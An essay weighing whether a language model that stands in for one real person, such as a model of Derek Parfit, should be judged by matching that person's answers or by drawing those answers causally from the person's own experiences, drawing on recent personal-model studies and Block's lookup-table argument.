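# Behavioural and causal resemblance as criteria for a model that stands in for a particular person

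## Models that answer in a particular person's place

A personal model is a language-model system built to answer new questions as one particular person, the source person, would. Many researchers and most vendors call it a digital twin, a term borrowed from engineering, where it means a computer model of a machine, updated continuously from sensor readings. The system is built on a base model, a general language model with no added information about the source person. Its builders then add the personal record, which can include interviews, messages, survey answers and diaries. A chatbot told to answer like a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio is not a personal model. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) separate such coarse personas, which represent a segment of people, from detailed models of one real individual. They point out that a researcher can combine individuals into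 any segment but cannot break a segment back down into individuals.

Survey and market researchers question personal models in place of respondents, and one vendor, Simile, raised $100 million in February 2026. In medicine, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a "personalized patient preference predictor" in 2024, which would infer from a patient's digital traces what treatment the patient would want when no longer able to decide. Companies sell bereaved families "griefbots" that imitate the dead, and *His Girlfriend Died. Eight Years Later, An AI Version Of Her Replied* (Simon-Lawrence, 2026) describes one case. Some executives delegate conversations to models of themselves. Jeremy Allaire, who runs the stablecoin company Circle, lets more than 1,000 employees consult an agent trained on his interviews, public writing and internal communications, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm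 not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* (Stoller, 2026) describes TwinCafe, a platform that turns a job seeker's résumé and work samples into a double that recruiters can question before they meet the candidate.

In all of these uses, someone may act on an answer that the source person never gave. One standard for such an answer is that it match what the person would have said. A stricter standard also requires that it come from the person's own life. Whether a system can meet the stricter standard, and whether anyone can check that it does, depends a good deal on how its builders put the personal record into it.

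### Where a memory sits

For a personal model, a memory is a stored description of something the source person experienced, such as a diary entry about a trip. Builders have three main ways to give the base model these memories.

The simplest method is to place the personal record in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2026) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They pasted each transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a prompt that told the model to imitate that person, then asked it survey questions. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) used questionnaires instead, with 2,058 participants answering 500 questions over three sessions. The researchers held back 88 of these questions for testing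 and put the rest in the prompt as plain text, with the options shown and the answers chosen. Neither procedure changes the base model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model outputs. Because the personal record is text in the prompt, anyone with access can read, edit or delete it before asking the next question.

Retrieval keeps the record in an outside store and searches it for each question. Software splits the record into pieces and converts each piece into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then converts the question in the same way and copies the closest pieces into the prompt. *InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) did this with the published interviews of well-known people, fetching the 100 earlier question-and-answer pairs closest to each new question. When it used 100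 random pairs instead, the answers resembled the person's real ones somewhat less (3.38 against 3.52 on a five-point scale), so the choice of memories does affect the answers. A memory stays in the store permanently, but it can affect an answer only if the search selects it for that prompt.

Fine-tuning continues the base model's training on the personal record, which changes the model's weights. Retraining a whole model for every customer would be expensive, so builders usually freeze the base model and train an adapter, a small set of additional weights. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) describes a two-stage procedure. Builders first train an adapter on many users so that the model learns the task, and merge it into the base weights. They then train a second adapter for each user on that person's history, with each past record serving as one training example. After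 this training, the effect of each record is spread over many weights, along with the effects of all the others, so the model contains no passage that someone could delete to remove it.

Builders often combine the methods, using fine-tuning for a person's tone and retrieval for the facts. A comparison by Li and colleagues on one small open model partly supports this division. Adapters trained on a single person's interviews matched that person's personality profile better than 100 interview excerpts in the prompt did, but 16.6 percent of their answers contradicted known facts about the person, compared with 13.8 percent with the excerpts. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning captures how a person communicates but not what the person knows. This conclusion is a little too simple, because the same adapters did better on multiple-choice questions of fact.

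A memory can also be stored in the base model without the builders choosing to put it there, because the original training data may have included text about the source person. When Li and colleagues gave a larger model only a famous person's name, it chose the right option on 85.9 percent of multiple-choice questions drawn from that person's interviews. Adding 1,000 interview answers to the prompt raised this only to 89.3 percent. Some of the correct answers were surely good guesses, but removing an item from a public figure's personal record does not guarantee that the system no longer contains it.

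### The Parfit example

Derek Parfit (1942–2017) was an Oxford moral philosopher and a serious photographer. The University of Oxford's *The Man from All Souls* records that he thought only Venice and St Petersburg worth the trouble and visited both every year with his camera. Suppose someone asks a personal model of Parfit whether he enjoyed taking photographs, and the model answers yes. It may have answered yes because many people like Parfit enjoy photography, or because the personal record contains his trips to photograph Venice, and the reader can't tell which from the answer alone.

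The example comes from *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, in which Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) argue that nobody should call these systems twins. They reason that a twin is a separate individual who is strongly similar to the original, so what it means to call a model someone's twin depends on how the two are supposed to be similar. They offer three readings, each of which adds requirements to those of the one before.

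On the behaviourist reading, similar output is enough. The model has to produce answers that Parfit, or people who knew him well, would recognise as his. They need not match the exact words he would have used, since people's own answers vary with their mood and with whom they last talked to. Annoni and colleagues suggest a variant of the Turing test in which people familiar with the source person try to tell the real messages from the model's. Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues had already run such a test on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, using ten philosophical questions and presenting each of his answers alongside four from the model. Experts on Dennett's work and readers of a philosophy blog each identified the real answer about half the time, compared with one time in five by chance. However, the model was a fine-tuned GPT-3, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

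The representational reading adds two requirements. The model must have access to the facts, memories and experiences that shaped the person, and it must show unified agency, meaning that it holds the same beliefs and values whether the conversation is about work, family or friends. A model trained only on Parfit's philosophical writings fails this test however well it argues, because it has no information about the photographs or his friendships.

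The phenomenal reading adds consciousness. A digital Parfit would have to experience the conversation from the inside, much as Parfit would have.

The demand for right outputs for the right reasons falls under the representational reading. It is easy to place it under the phenomenal reading instead, because the paper's summary table describes that reading as similarity in "underlying processes". But Annoni and colleagues bring up Venice while discussing access to information. They want the memory of the trips to "play a causal role in shaping the model's outputs", which doesn't require the model to feel anything. They also write that similar access to information implies a similar causal relation between the information and the output, but this doesn't follow. A model can have all of Parfit's diary entries in its prompt and still answer from a stereotype about Oxford dons. The demand that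 the model use a memory, and not just have it available, therefore has to be stated and defended separately.

### Two criteria, and two kinds of causal claim

Under the behavioural criterion, a personal model is a good stand-in if its answers match the source person's closely enough. The causal criterion also requires the answers to come from the source person's own experiences in a suitable way.

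Each definition contains a phrase that needs to be specified. "Closely enough" could mean as closely as people match themselves. Participants in the study by Park and colleagues repeated their own survey answers 79.5 percent of the time after two weeks, and the best prompted models reached 72.8 percent. "In a suitable way" is harder to specify, and philosophers who study memory disagree about which routes from an experience to a later report are suitable. The word "also" makes the causal criterion the stricter of the two, since a model that meets it in full must match the person as well. The causal requirement it adds is separate from matching, and a model could meet either one without the other.

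That demand has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form is causal dependence. An answer depends causally on a memory if changing or removing the memory would change the answer or its probability. For example, a model might answer "yes" with 95 percent probability when asked whether Parfit enjoyed photography. If removing only the Venice entries from his record lowers that probability to 70 percent, the answer depended on those entries, even though "yes" is still the most likely reply.

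Causal resemblance also requires the memory to change the model's answer in the way the experience changes the source person's answer, so a memory can strongly influence the model and still not meet this criterion.

Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Weights*, describe what looks like a real case of a model that can answer in a person's place. They collected the web pages behind 150 people's Google search histories and trained one adapter per person on top of a very small base model. Each adapter predicted unseen text from its own person's browsing better than text from other people's, so it had learned something specific to that person. The researchers then tested the models on 36 four-option knowledge questions that the participants had already answered. Where a participant had been right, the adapter raised the probability of the correct option. Where a participant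 had been wrong, it lowered the probability of the option they had chosen by about four percentage points, which made the model less like them on those questions.

Wigbels and colleagues tentatively suggest that people look up many things they never retain, so a model trained on those pages can answer questions that its source person cannot. They cannot rule out that almost any web text would have helped such a small model with some of the questions. In that case, those answers would depend on the adapter's training but hardly on whose browsing was used for it.

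Matching and influence vary separately, which gives four combinations. The model answers in the table below are invented, but the facts that make them right or wrong are real. One concerns the kind of picture Parfit wanted. His wife, the philosopher Janet Radcliffe Richards, told the New Statesman (2018) that he employed a professional retoucher, who routinely removed people, litter and telephone wires from his photographs and once removed the scaffolding from the front of San Marco.

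| | Venice entries influence the answer | Venice entries have no influence |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | Asked whether Parfit enjoyed photography, the model answers yes. Without the entries it would be much less likely to. | Asked the same question, the model answers yes with or without the entries, because many people like him enjoy photography. |
| **Answer wrong** | Asked what he wanted in a picture, the model answers crowds and street life, which it infers from his many trips to a busy city. Without the entries it would not. | Asked where he most liked to take photographs, the model answers Paris with or without the entries, because the search never retrieves them. |

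Models in the top right cell satisfy the behavioural criterion but not the causal one. From the outside, they are hard to distinguish from models in the cell beside it. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) observes that many existing systems leave implicit how a person's earlier answers lead to the prediction. Low average error does not settle which cell a model belongs in either. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that models with low average error often stay close to what one would predict for people in general.

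The bottom left cell has influence without a match. The example there shows only causal dependence, because the trips pushed Parfit towards empty, timeless views while the entries about them push the model towards crowds. The stronger demand can also be met without a match. Suppose Parfit would have named Venice as the city to photograph one last time. The Venice entries make the model more likely to answer "Venice", just as the trips inclined him towards it, but the record contains three times as much about St Petersburg, so the model answers "St Petersburg". That answer is wrong even though the Venice entries had the right influence.

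A place in the top left cell does not establish resemblance either. The model might move from "trips to Venice" to "tourist" to "likes taking pictures". Its answer would then depend on the entries, but it would stay the same if someone changed every "Venice" in the record to "Rome", even though Parfit apparently did not think Rome worth the journey. Editing a memory in this way can reveal more about its role than deleting it.

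The comparison also requires knowing whether Parfit's own answer depended on his trips to Venice, and nobody knows that. Annoni and colleagues say only that "perhaps" he came to love photography through the trips. He may equally have gone to Venice because he already loved photography. Appleyard (2018), in *What truth looks like*, mentions that Parfit had aphantasia, the inability to form mental images. Someone who cannot picture a view might want to photograph it for that reason, which has little to do with any particular trip. Deleting the Venice entries would show whether the model's answer depends on them, but not whether Parfit's answer depended on the trips.

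## The case that matching a person's behaviour is enough

The case for the behavioural criterion starts from the fact that it is much easier to check whether an answer matches a person than to find out what caused that person to give it. We can compare an answer with Parfit's writings and interviews, or ask people who knew him, but nobody can now find out whether he loved photography because of Venice. Defenders of the criterion can agree that a person's answers have causes in that person's life and still hold that someone who needs a stand-in does not have to know those causes.

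People who use a personal model act on its answers. Suppose a doctor treating an unconscious patient has two models of that patient that would give the same answer to every possible question, but only one draws on the patient's memories. The doctor would choose the same treatment with either model, so it is hard to say what the doctor would gain by insisting on the one with the memories.

People also hold human stand-ins to this standard. When a wife tells doctors what her husband would want, she relies on what she remembers of him, since she does not have his memories. The doctors may wonder whether she knows him well enough to be right, but they do not ask whether she reached her answer the way he would have.

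The best-known argument for judging by behaviour comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Some critics argued that a machine without feelings would not be thinking, whatever it typed. Turing replied that we cannot observe other people's feelings either, yet by polite convention we assume that they think.

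Turing's game tests whether a machine can pass for a human, so a machine could win it without resembling anyone in particular. The behavioural criterion is stricter because it requires a match to one person. It is less demanding in another way, since a stand-in only has to give the answers that person would give, and someone who thinks Turing was wrong about minds can still accept it.

The causes of behaviour are also hard to inspect, both in a fine-tuned model's weights and in the source person. If a standard can't be checked, builders can claim to meet it without evidence. Comparing the model's answers with the person's doesn't require knowing what caused them.

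The economist Milton Friedman made the general form of this argument in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. He argued that a theory should be judged by its predictions, in reply to critics who objected that economic theories rest on false assumptions, such as that firms calculate exactly how to maximise profit. In his example, one can predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that he plays as if he knew the equations of motion, even if he has never seen them. A personal model of Parfit might likewise answer as if it had been to Venice. But Friedman required the predictions to concern facts that the theorist did not already have, and to be about the kind of thing the theory is for. By this standard, repeating the personal record is no evidence that a model is good, and success with questions about films is little evidence that it will succeed with medical ones.

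### Three kinds of match

"Matching" a person's behaviour can mean meeting any of several standards, some much harder than others. The easiest is that people who have never met the person find the model's answer believable as that person's. A harder one is that people who know the person can't pick out the real answer more often than they would by chance.

The hardest requirement is that the model answer correctly across a wide range of new and hypothetical questions. People do not always give the same reply, so this is best stated in probabilities. Let *p*(*a*|*q*) be the probability that the person gives answer *a* to question *q*, and *m*(*a*|*q*) the probability that the model does. The distance between them on that question is half the sum of |*p* − *m*| over all possible answers. If Parfit would say yes to a question on nine days out of ten and the model says yes seven times out of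 ten, the distance is 0.2. This distance must stay small for nearly every question in a wide set, including questions that nobody ever put to the person.

Annoni and colleagues reject a test that demands the person's exact reply in each situation, partly because nobody could verify the result in most cases. Using probabilities allows for variation in a person's replies but doesn't make the result easier to verify. Defenders of the behavioural criterion also have to accept that even a machine that looked up every reply in a gigantic table, as the philosopher Ned Block imagined, would satisfy the requirement of correctness.

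### Recognition by strangers, experts and friends

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, directly compared strangers and friends as judges. A volunteer gave them more than 72,000 private messages from a ten-year period. They used these to build five systems on one small open model, some with fine-tuning, some with retrieval or a similar memory, and some with both. Seven of the judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and the other five were strangers who had read a short profile. The judges ranked six replies to each of 60 prompts by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. One reply was the volunteer's and the others came from the five systems, so a judge guessing at random would put the real reply first one time in six.

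In head-to-head comparisons, the strangers judged a system that looked up memories but had no fine-tuning to be more like the volunteer than the volunteer's own replies. The friends most often put the real replies first, and they found the systems without fine-tuning the least convincing. The study had only one volunteer and twelve judges, but it is a good reason not to accept plausibility to strangers as evidence of anything more. A recruiter who questions a job seeker's AI double is in the same position as the strangers.

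Researchers cite the model of Daniel Dennett both for and against personal models. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) did not pick the model's best answers to each question. They used the first four outputs that were long enough and did not contain the words "Interviewer" or "Dennett", and cut them to about the length of Dennett's reply. The 25 experts identified Dennett's reply 51 percent of the time on average, although the researchers had expected at least 80 percent. The 302 blog readers averaged 48 percent. Another 98 online participants, whom the researchers assumed mostly did not know Dennett's work, averaged 24 percent, slightly above the 20 percent expected from guessing.

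Annoni and colleagues count this as a failure, arguing that experts and blog readers could reliably tell the model from Dennett. Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* treats the same result as a success. The review *From Text to Discovery* (2026) takes a middle position, reporting that experts beat chance, but by less than anticipated. The model did fail if the standard is that experts should do no better than guessing. But "reliably" is too strong a word for judges who were wrong about half the time. Suppose an expert recognises Dennett's answer on a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest. Matching the experts' score requires *k* + (1 − *k*)/5 = 0.51, so *k* is about 0.39.

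The experts' actual performance was less even than that. According to Schwitzgebel's blog post *Results* (2022), the share who were right ranged from 20 percent on the hardest question to 80 percent on the easiest. The post also reports ratings that people on both sides tend to leave out. The experts rated each answer from 1 ("not at all like what Dennett might say") to 5 ("exactly like"), and Dennett's own answers averaged 3.5 while the model's averaged 2.3. An expert picks wrongly if any one of the model's four answers seems more like Dennett than his own answer does, whereas someone using a personal model gets a single answer, and the typical one was only a little like him.

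Schwitzgebel insists that this was not a Turing test, because the experts could not ask a follow-up question. Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) allowed follow-up questions in *IMPersona*. They built models of 12 people and recruited 114 participants who already knew them. Each participant held three-minute text chats, sometimes with the real person and sometimes with a model, and said after each one which it had been. The best system, a small model fine-tuned on the person's messages and given a searchable memory, passed as human in 44 percent of its chats. The best system that copied the person's style through prompting alone passed in 25 percent. The real people passed in only 71 percent, because suspicious participants sometimes took them for machines. A model would therefore have had to pass in 71 percent of its chats to count as indistinguishable.

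Some of the questions that exposed the models had little to do with who the person was. Participants who asked about current events, such as the recent Super Bowl halftime show, or asked where the other party was at that moment, consistently caught them. A model with no access to news and no physical location fails such questions however well it has captured someone's opinions. Being close to the person did not help much either. Shi and colleagues found that the only participant traits that predicted who would spot the model were texting the person often and having used AI systems before. Friends and siblings who rarely texted the person did badly, since they may have known what the person would decide about a job offer but not whether they use full stops.

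The models in these three studies date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores set no ceiling for current ones.

### Correction by the source person

The source person seems the obvious judge of whether a model behaves like them. For Annoni and colleagues, the ideal test is self-recognition, in which the person reads the model's answers and judges whether they could have said them and would be willing to endorse them. *Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) makes this test part of building the model. The term "sideloading" comes from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, in which a man who expects to die adjusts a model of himself until it is indistinguishable from him.

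Alexey Turchin made a sideload, a model of himself, by putting the facts that best predicted his behaviour into a very long prompt and adding diaries and chat logs as separate files. He then questioned the model and corrected it, adding a fact when it got an event wrong and a rule, such as "be less rude", when it got the tone wrong. After about a month, he estimated that it was right on 70 percent of facts about his life. He put it at 20 percent for "vibe", meaning style and personality as he and his acquaintances judged them, and near zero for original ideas. When he asked for an interesting tweet, the result was usually banal. These are one man's rough estimates of his own model, but the gap between the scores for facts and vibe is large enough to take seriously.

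Only the source person can check a private memory, or say "I would never do that" about a situation that has not come up. Self-recognition is therefore the most direct test of correctness on new questions. But Annoni and colleagues note that people differ in how readily they accept an answer as their own. Someone may also correct a model towards the person they would like to be. Turchin and Sitelew list the model's possible influence on the source person as a drawback of the method. If Turchin began to talk like his sideload, the two would match more closely even though the sideload had not improved.

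A person's approval of their model's answers may prove little. In one conversation, Turchin's model produced an explanation of how his interest in transhumanism, the movement to extend human life and abilities through technology, had followed from events in kindergarten. He had never thought of this explanation, but he found it logical and valid. He could have agreed with it whether it identified a real cause he had overlooked or was just a good story.

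People do not always endorse what they said. When asked whether we could ever build a robot with beliefs, Dennett wrote that today's smart machines have none because they are not autonomous agents. He later told Schwitzgebel that he wished he had added a sentence, since he did regard chess computers as agents of a very limited kind. A model that included that qualification would have matched Dennett's view better than his own reply did, but would have scored lower for it in any comparison with that reply.

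These corrections aren't possible once the person is dead. Igor Kiriluk, a Moscow researcher and organiser of meetups, died suddenly in September 2022. In early 2026 friends made a sideload of him with his mother's permission. The record was about 4,000 pages, half of it private correspondence and much of the rest scientific publications, together with his mother's recollections. Kiriluk had never kept a diary, so the record contained very little that he had written only for himself.

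Kiriluk's friends and mother had to judge the model in his place. One close friend thought it conveyed his style, slang and interests very accurately. Other people disliked it, but mostly because of their beliefs about consciousness or religion, which are not evidence of whether it resembled him. More seriously, the judges were not independent of the model. After each conversation the system updated a list of facts that took priority over the original record, and it gave high confidence to what six trusted people said. Over time this moves the model towards his friends' picture of him, which only Kiriluk could have corrected, and the same friends then judge whether it is like him. The model reported no flaws in itself, but that report was also an output of the system they were assessing.

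A builder can hold back some of the dead person's real messages and test whether the model predicts them. This restores some independent checking, but only on questions the person answered while alive. Kiriluk, for example, left a doctoral thesis unfinished. His sideload keeps bringing it up, and its builders hope it will complete the work, but nobody would be able to say whether he would have finished it that way.

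### Sounding like someone and deciding like them

A common objection to the behavioural criterion is that a model can sound like a person and still not decide as the person would. The recognition studies partly support this objection. On the question about robots with beliefs, only five of the 25 experts picked Dennett's own answer. Eleven picked an output claiming that some existing robots have beliefs and desires, which contradicts what he had written. That output cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, as Dennett often did, and read like him.

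Something similar happened in the messaging study. One prompt asked whether the volunteer preferred the opportunities of big cities or the slower pace of small ones, and the volunteer chose big cities. One fine-tuned system replied that both had their appeal. Another system, without fine-tuning, replied that it leaned towards big cities but wanted some quiet now and then. The judges gave the evasive reply a slightly better average rank (3.33 against 3.67, where lower is better). This is a single prompt, but it shows that a judge asked "does this sound like them?" can prefer a reply that leaves the question unanswered.

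Whether a model gets a person's style or substance right depends largely on how its builders put the person's record into it. Turchin's model did much better on facts than on style. In the study by Shi and colleagues, adding a searchable memory raised the model's ratings on personal topics, such as a favourite holiday, from 3.50 to 4.17 on a seven-point scale. Its ratings on general topics, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, fell from 3.48 to 3.19, apparently because the model brought up remembered details where they did not belong. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat and retrieval helped most with opinions.

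Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to measure these abilities separately in *TwinVoice*. In one task, the model reads a person's old social media posts, then sees a new post with four real replies and picks the one that person wrote. On a sample of 50 items, GPT-5 was right 60 percent of the time and three human annotators averaged 64 percent, a difference of two items. Chance is 25 percent. Across the whole benchmark, which also covers private chats and characters from novels, the models did best on word choice and consistency of opinion, and worst on tone and recalling details from the person's history. Choosing a reply was also much easier than writing one. GPT-5 chose correctly 71 percent of the time on average, but when it wrote its own reply, a judge model picked that reply over three wrong ones only 48.5 percent of the time. A multiple-choice score may therefore overstate how well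 a model would do in conversation.

A defender of the behavioural criterion can accept all of this, because deciding is behaviour too. The objection counts against recognition as a test, since a judge's overall impression mixes tone with content. A tester can avoid that problem by comparing the model's choices on new questions with the person's and ignoring phrasing, as survey-prediction studies do.

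The defender can also use a wide range of questions to answer the Parfit example. A model that relies on what many people like Parfit enjoy will correctly say that he enjoyed photography. But a tester can then ask where he went, whether he would have gone to Rome instead, and what he would have wanted removed from a picture of San Marco. The stereotype will soon stop giving the right answers, so a model that keeps getting them right must have information about Parfit in particular. On this view, a tester who examines a broad enough range of behaviour can learn most of what people hope to learn from inspecting causes.

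But people often want a stand-in to answer questions on which it cannot be tested. The doctor can check a model against choices that the patient made while well, but must then trust it on a choice that the patient never faced. Another of Friedman's examples shows how this can go wrong. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum predicts very well how long a compact ball will take to drop from a roof, but is wildly wrong about a feather. Someone would have reason to expect this failure if they knew that the formula ignores air resistance, but not if they had only seen it succeed with balls.

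## The case that answers must come from the person's own experiences

The causal criterion has at least three versions, which differ in how much they require, and its defenders do not all support the same one. An argument for a modest version is easily mistaken for an argument for a demanding one.

The information version requires only that an answer depend on information about the source person. Swapping Parfit's record for another philosopher's would change the model's answer, or at least its probability. The experience version requires the answer to depend on particular experiences that bear on the question. An answer about photography would have to depend on something like Parfit's trips to Venice, not just on a line in the record saying that he liked photography. The process version requires the model to get from the experience to the answer the way the person does. If Parfit would have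 answered by thinking back to one winter morning in Venice and how much he had enjoyed it, the model would have to do something equivalent. Causal resemblance falls between the experience and process versions, because it specifies what effect a memory must have on the answer but not how that effect comes about.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued against the idea that intelligence is just the ability to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason, not being clever. He imagined a machine whose programmers list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour, and keep those in which one party's contributions make sense. The list is enormous but finite, because people can type only so much in an hour. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations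 that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. It repeats this after each reply, using the conversations that begin with everything typed so far. The machine would respond sensibly to anything, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", since its programmers had thought of every clever reply in advance.

This machine is very close to a personal model. Block expected that the programmers would have to simulate a definite personality with a definite history to make the replies convincing, and he suggested his Aunt Bertha. They could even work out exactly what she would say from a psychological theory of her. The table would then match Aunt Bertha on every question that anyone could put to it in an hour. As an argument against the behavioural criterion, the example goes like this:

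1. A machine that looks up its replies in a table could give every answer that Aunt Bertha would give.
2. Such a machine does not think.
3. A good stand-in for a person has to think.
4. So giving the answers that the person would give is not enough to make a good stand-in.

Block defended only the first two premises. Using his machine against the behavioural criterion also requires the third, and the best behaviourist reply is to reject it. People accept that a will settles what happens to a dead woman's house, even though a will cannot think. Likewise, if Aunt Bertha's family wanted to know whether she would have sold the house to a developer, the machine's table would be enough.

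Behaviourists have also disputed the other premises. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If that is right, a good enough behavioural test would expose the machine. Others object that nobody could build it. Block himself calculated that, supposing 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of 20 words and 100 sentences in an hour, there would be 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that he needed only a logically possible machine, because he was refuting a claim about the concept of intelligence. The reply works for his purpose but doesn't help someone choosing between real systems. If an actual model does well on a broad and unpredictable range of questions, we can be confident that it is not a table of this kind.

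Even if the third premise is granted, the argument gives little support to any version of the causal criterion. The table's answers depend on information about Aunt Bertha and, if the programmers consulted her history, on her particular experiences, so only the process version clearly excludes the table. But Block concluded only that some kinds of processing rule out intelligence, and he allowed that intelligent beings might process information differently from one another. He imagined Martians who trade with us and enjoy our films, but whose psychological mechanisms are very different from ours. Calling them unintelligent for that reason would, he thought, be crude chauvinism. A personal model might likewise reach Aunt Bertha's answers by a process that differs from hers but is more than lookup.

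A variant in one of Block's footnotes, where he remarks that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, is more useful to defenders of the causal criterion. An accidental table could match Aunt Bertha perfectly even though she played no part in causing it, so it would fail all three versions of the criterion. Most people would refuse to rely on it, but probably because they would have no reason to expect its answers to be right. If they somehow knew the answers were right, it is much less clear what objection they would have.

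### People who differ from their group

Real personal models are more likely to answer from a stereotype than from a giant table. This suggests a more practical argument:

1. A model that answers only from a person's group memberships gives the same answer for everyone with those memberships.
2. Everyone differs from most members of their groups on some questions.
3. On those questions, the model will be wrong about the person.
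4. So the answers of a good stand-in must depend on something more specific than group membership.

Suppose 80 percent of retired Oxford philosophers enjoy photography. A model that answers yes for each of them will be wrong about the other 20 percent, who are the people for whom it matters most to have a personal model rather than a poll.

*Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem identity flattening. The paper is mainly about simulating whole populations for purposes such as urban planning, but much of its case applies to individuals. It quotes a finding by Wang and colleagues that GPT-4 produced greetings such as "Hey girl!" when prompted to be a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when prompted to be a white man. Newer models may be less crude than GPT-4, but the problem can return whenever the personal record lacks the relevant fact. Annoni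 and colleagues give the example of asking a model of Parfit for his favourite place to take photographs. If the answer isn't in the record and can't be inferred, the model will either reply that it doesn't know or make a plausible guess from the base model's general knowledge. A system with a rich record may therefore still answer some questions from group statistics.

Li, Wu and colleagues consider the objection that any workable simulator has to generalise about groups. They reply that they object only to generalising without modelling how age, race, class and contact with institutions combine to shape people's beliefs. This is a good reply for someone simulating a city, but a weaker one for someone simulating Parfit, because even a perfect account of how these traits combine would describe everyone who shares them. If one kept adding traits until the description fitted only Parfit, it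 would consist largely of facts about him.

The behaviourist's reply to this argument seems right. According to the third premise, the model gives wrong answers, so the behavioural criterion already counts against it. The argument shows that group statistics are a poor way to match a person, but it gives no reason to reject a model that does match.

As advice to people building such models, the argument supports a slightly stronger form of the information version, because "Oxford philosopher" is already information about Parfit and a model of him needs more than that. It does not support the experience version, because the questionnaire answers in *Twin-2K-500* can distinguish a participant from other people of the same age and occupation even if those answers describe nothing that happened to the participant.

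### Answers that ought to change

A model that matches someone today may not match them next year. Suppose Parfit had reluctantly spent a week in Rome and come home enchanted. Asked which cities were worth photographing, he would have added Rome as a third. A model based on what Oxford philosophers tend to like would have kept giving its old answer, because his age, nationality and profession would not have changed.

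1. New experiences change people's answers, and the change depends on what the experience was.
2. A model whose answers do not depend on the person's experiences cannot follow these changes.
3. So such a model will sooner or later stop matching the person, even if it matches now.

Li, Wu and colleagues claim that current models are bad at this kind of change. They say that most models, when asked a question such as "What if surveillance were community-led?", paraphrase their earlier position instead of working out what follows from the new assumption. They rely on other people's studies from 2025 or before, so the claim may not hold for current models. Annoni and colleagues raise a related worry, that people change over time whereas a language model is static once trained. A model's weights are static, but if the personal record is in the prompt or in a searchable store, someone can add Parfit's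 week in Rome to it on the evening he gets home.

A behaviourist can reply that changing one's answer is also behaviour. A tester can ask the model what it would say after a delightful week in Rome, or wait until the person has a new experience and then test the model again. Block gave a similar answer to a critic who objected that his machine would have no information about the latest events in the Middle East. He said the programmers could update the table periodically, or they could simulate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years. A model of a dead person is like this simulated Crusoe. Parfit will have no more experiences, so the only new experiences his model can fail to reflect are hypothetical.

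This reply is correct in principle, but a tester can try only a few of the experiences a living person might have. Someone who knew that the model's answers depended on the person's experiences, and changed as the person's own answers do, would have some reason to trust it on the untested ones. The argument therefore supports the experience version. It also supports causal resemblance, because a model whose answers showed less interest in Venice after the week in Rome would be no better than one whose answers did not change. It does not support the process version, because any mechanism that produced the right change would do.

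### Simulating the reasoning as well

Li, Wu and colleagues come closest to defending the process version. They argue that a simulated person should have "reasoning fidelity", meaning that it forms and revises beliefs through a structure like that of human causal reasoning. They divide this into three properties. An observer should be able to trace how the model reached a belief, the model should revise its beliefs predictably when circumstances change, and it should reuse pieces of reasoning from one topic in another. For example, if someone has explained their views on housing density and on public transport, the model should be able to combine the two when asked about building homes near stations.

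Their proposed system, GenMinds, starts with an interview in which a language model asks a person why they hold a view and what they think affects what. Software turns the answers into a graph of concepts, with arrows showing which concepts influence which. Each arrow is marked as a positive or negative influence and given a confidence score. In their example, an interviewee says that more transparency in surveillance helps investigations, which reduces crime and makes the public safer. The same person says that people worry less about privacy when they know how their data is used. The researchers then intervene on the graph by setting transparency to "high" and recalculating everything downstream of it. The probability that the person is concerned about privacy falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and the probability that they oppose surveillance falls from 0.7 to 0.2. These numbers only illustrate the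 method. To test it, someone would have to describe a more transparent scheme to the interviewee and see whether their opinion changed that much.

The paper also proposes a framework for such tests, called RECAP, short for "reconstructing causal paths". Each test item would contain a morally or socially complicated situation, people's real answers with their reasoning marked up by annotators, and a task such as explaining a position or responding to a changed assumption. RECAP would score a model in three ways:

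- Motif alignment measures how similar the model's graph of beliefs is to the human one.
- Belief coherence measures whether the model's chain of reasoning is consistent with itself.
- Counterfactual robustness measures whether its beliefs change sensibly after an intervention.

A personal model has to make the change that this person would make, even if it isn't sensible, so "sensibly" is the wrong standard. Belief coherence has a similar problem if the person is not coherent. Li, Wu and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, that human thinking is too messy and dependent on context for anyone to demand coherence of a simulation. They answer that they want "grounded incoherence" rather than perfect consistency, meaning that a model should contradict itself where people do and for similar reasons. That is a reasonable aim, but a score for internal consistency would not measure it.

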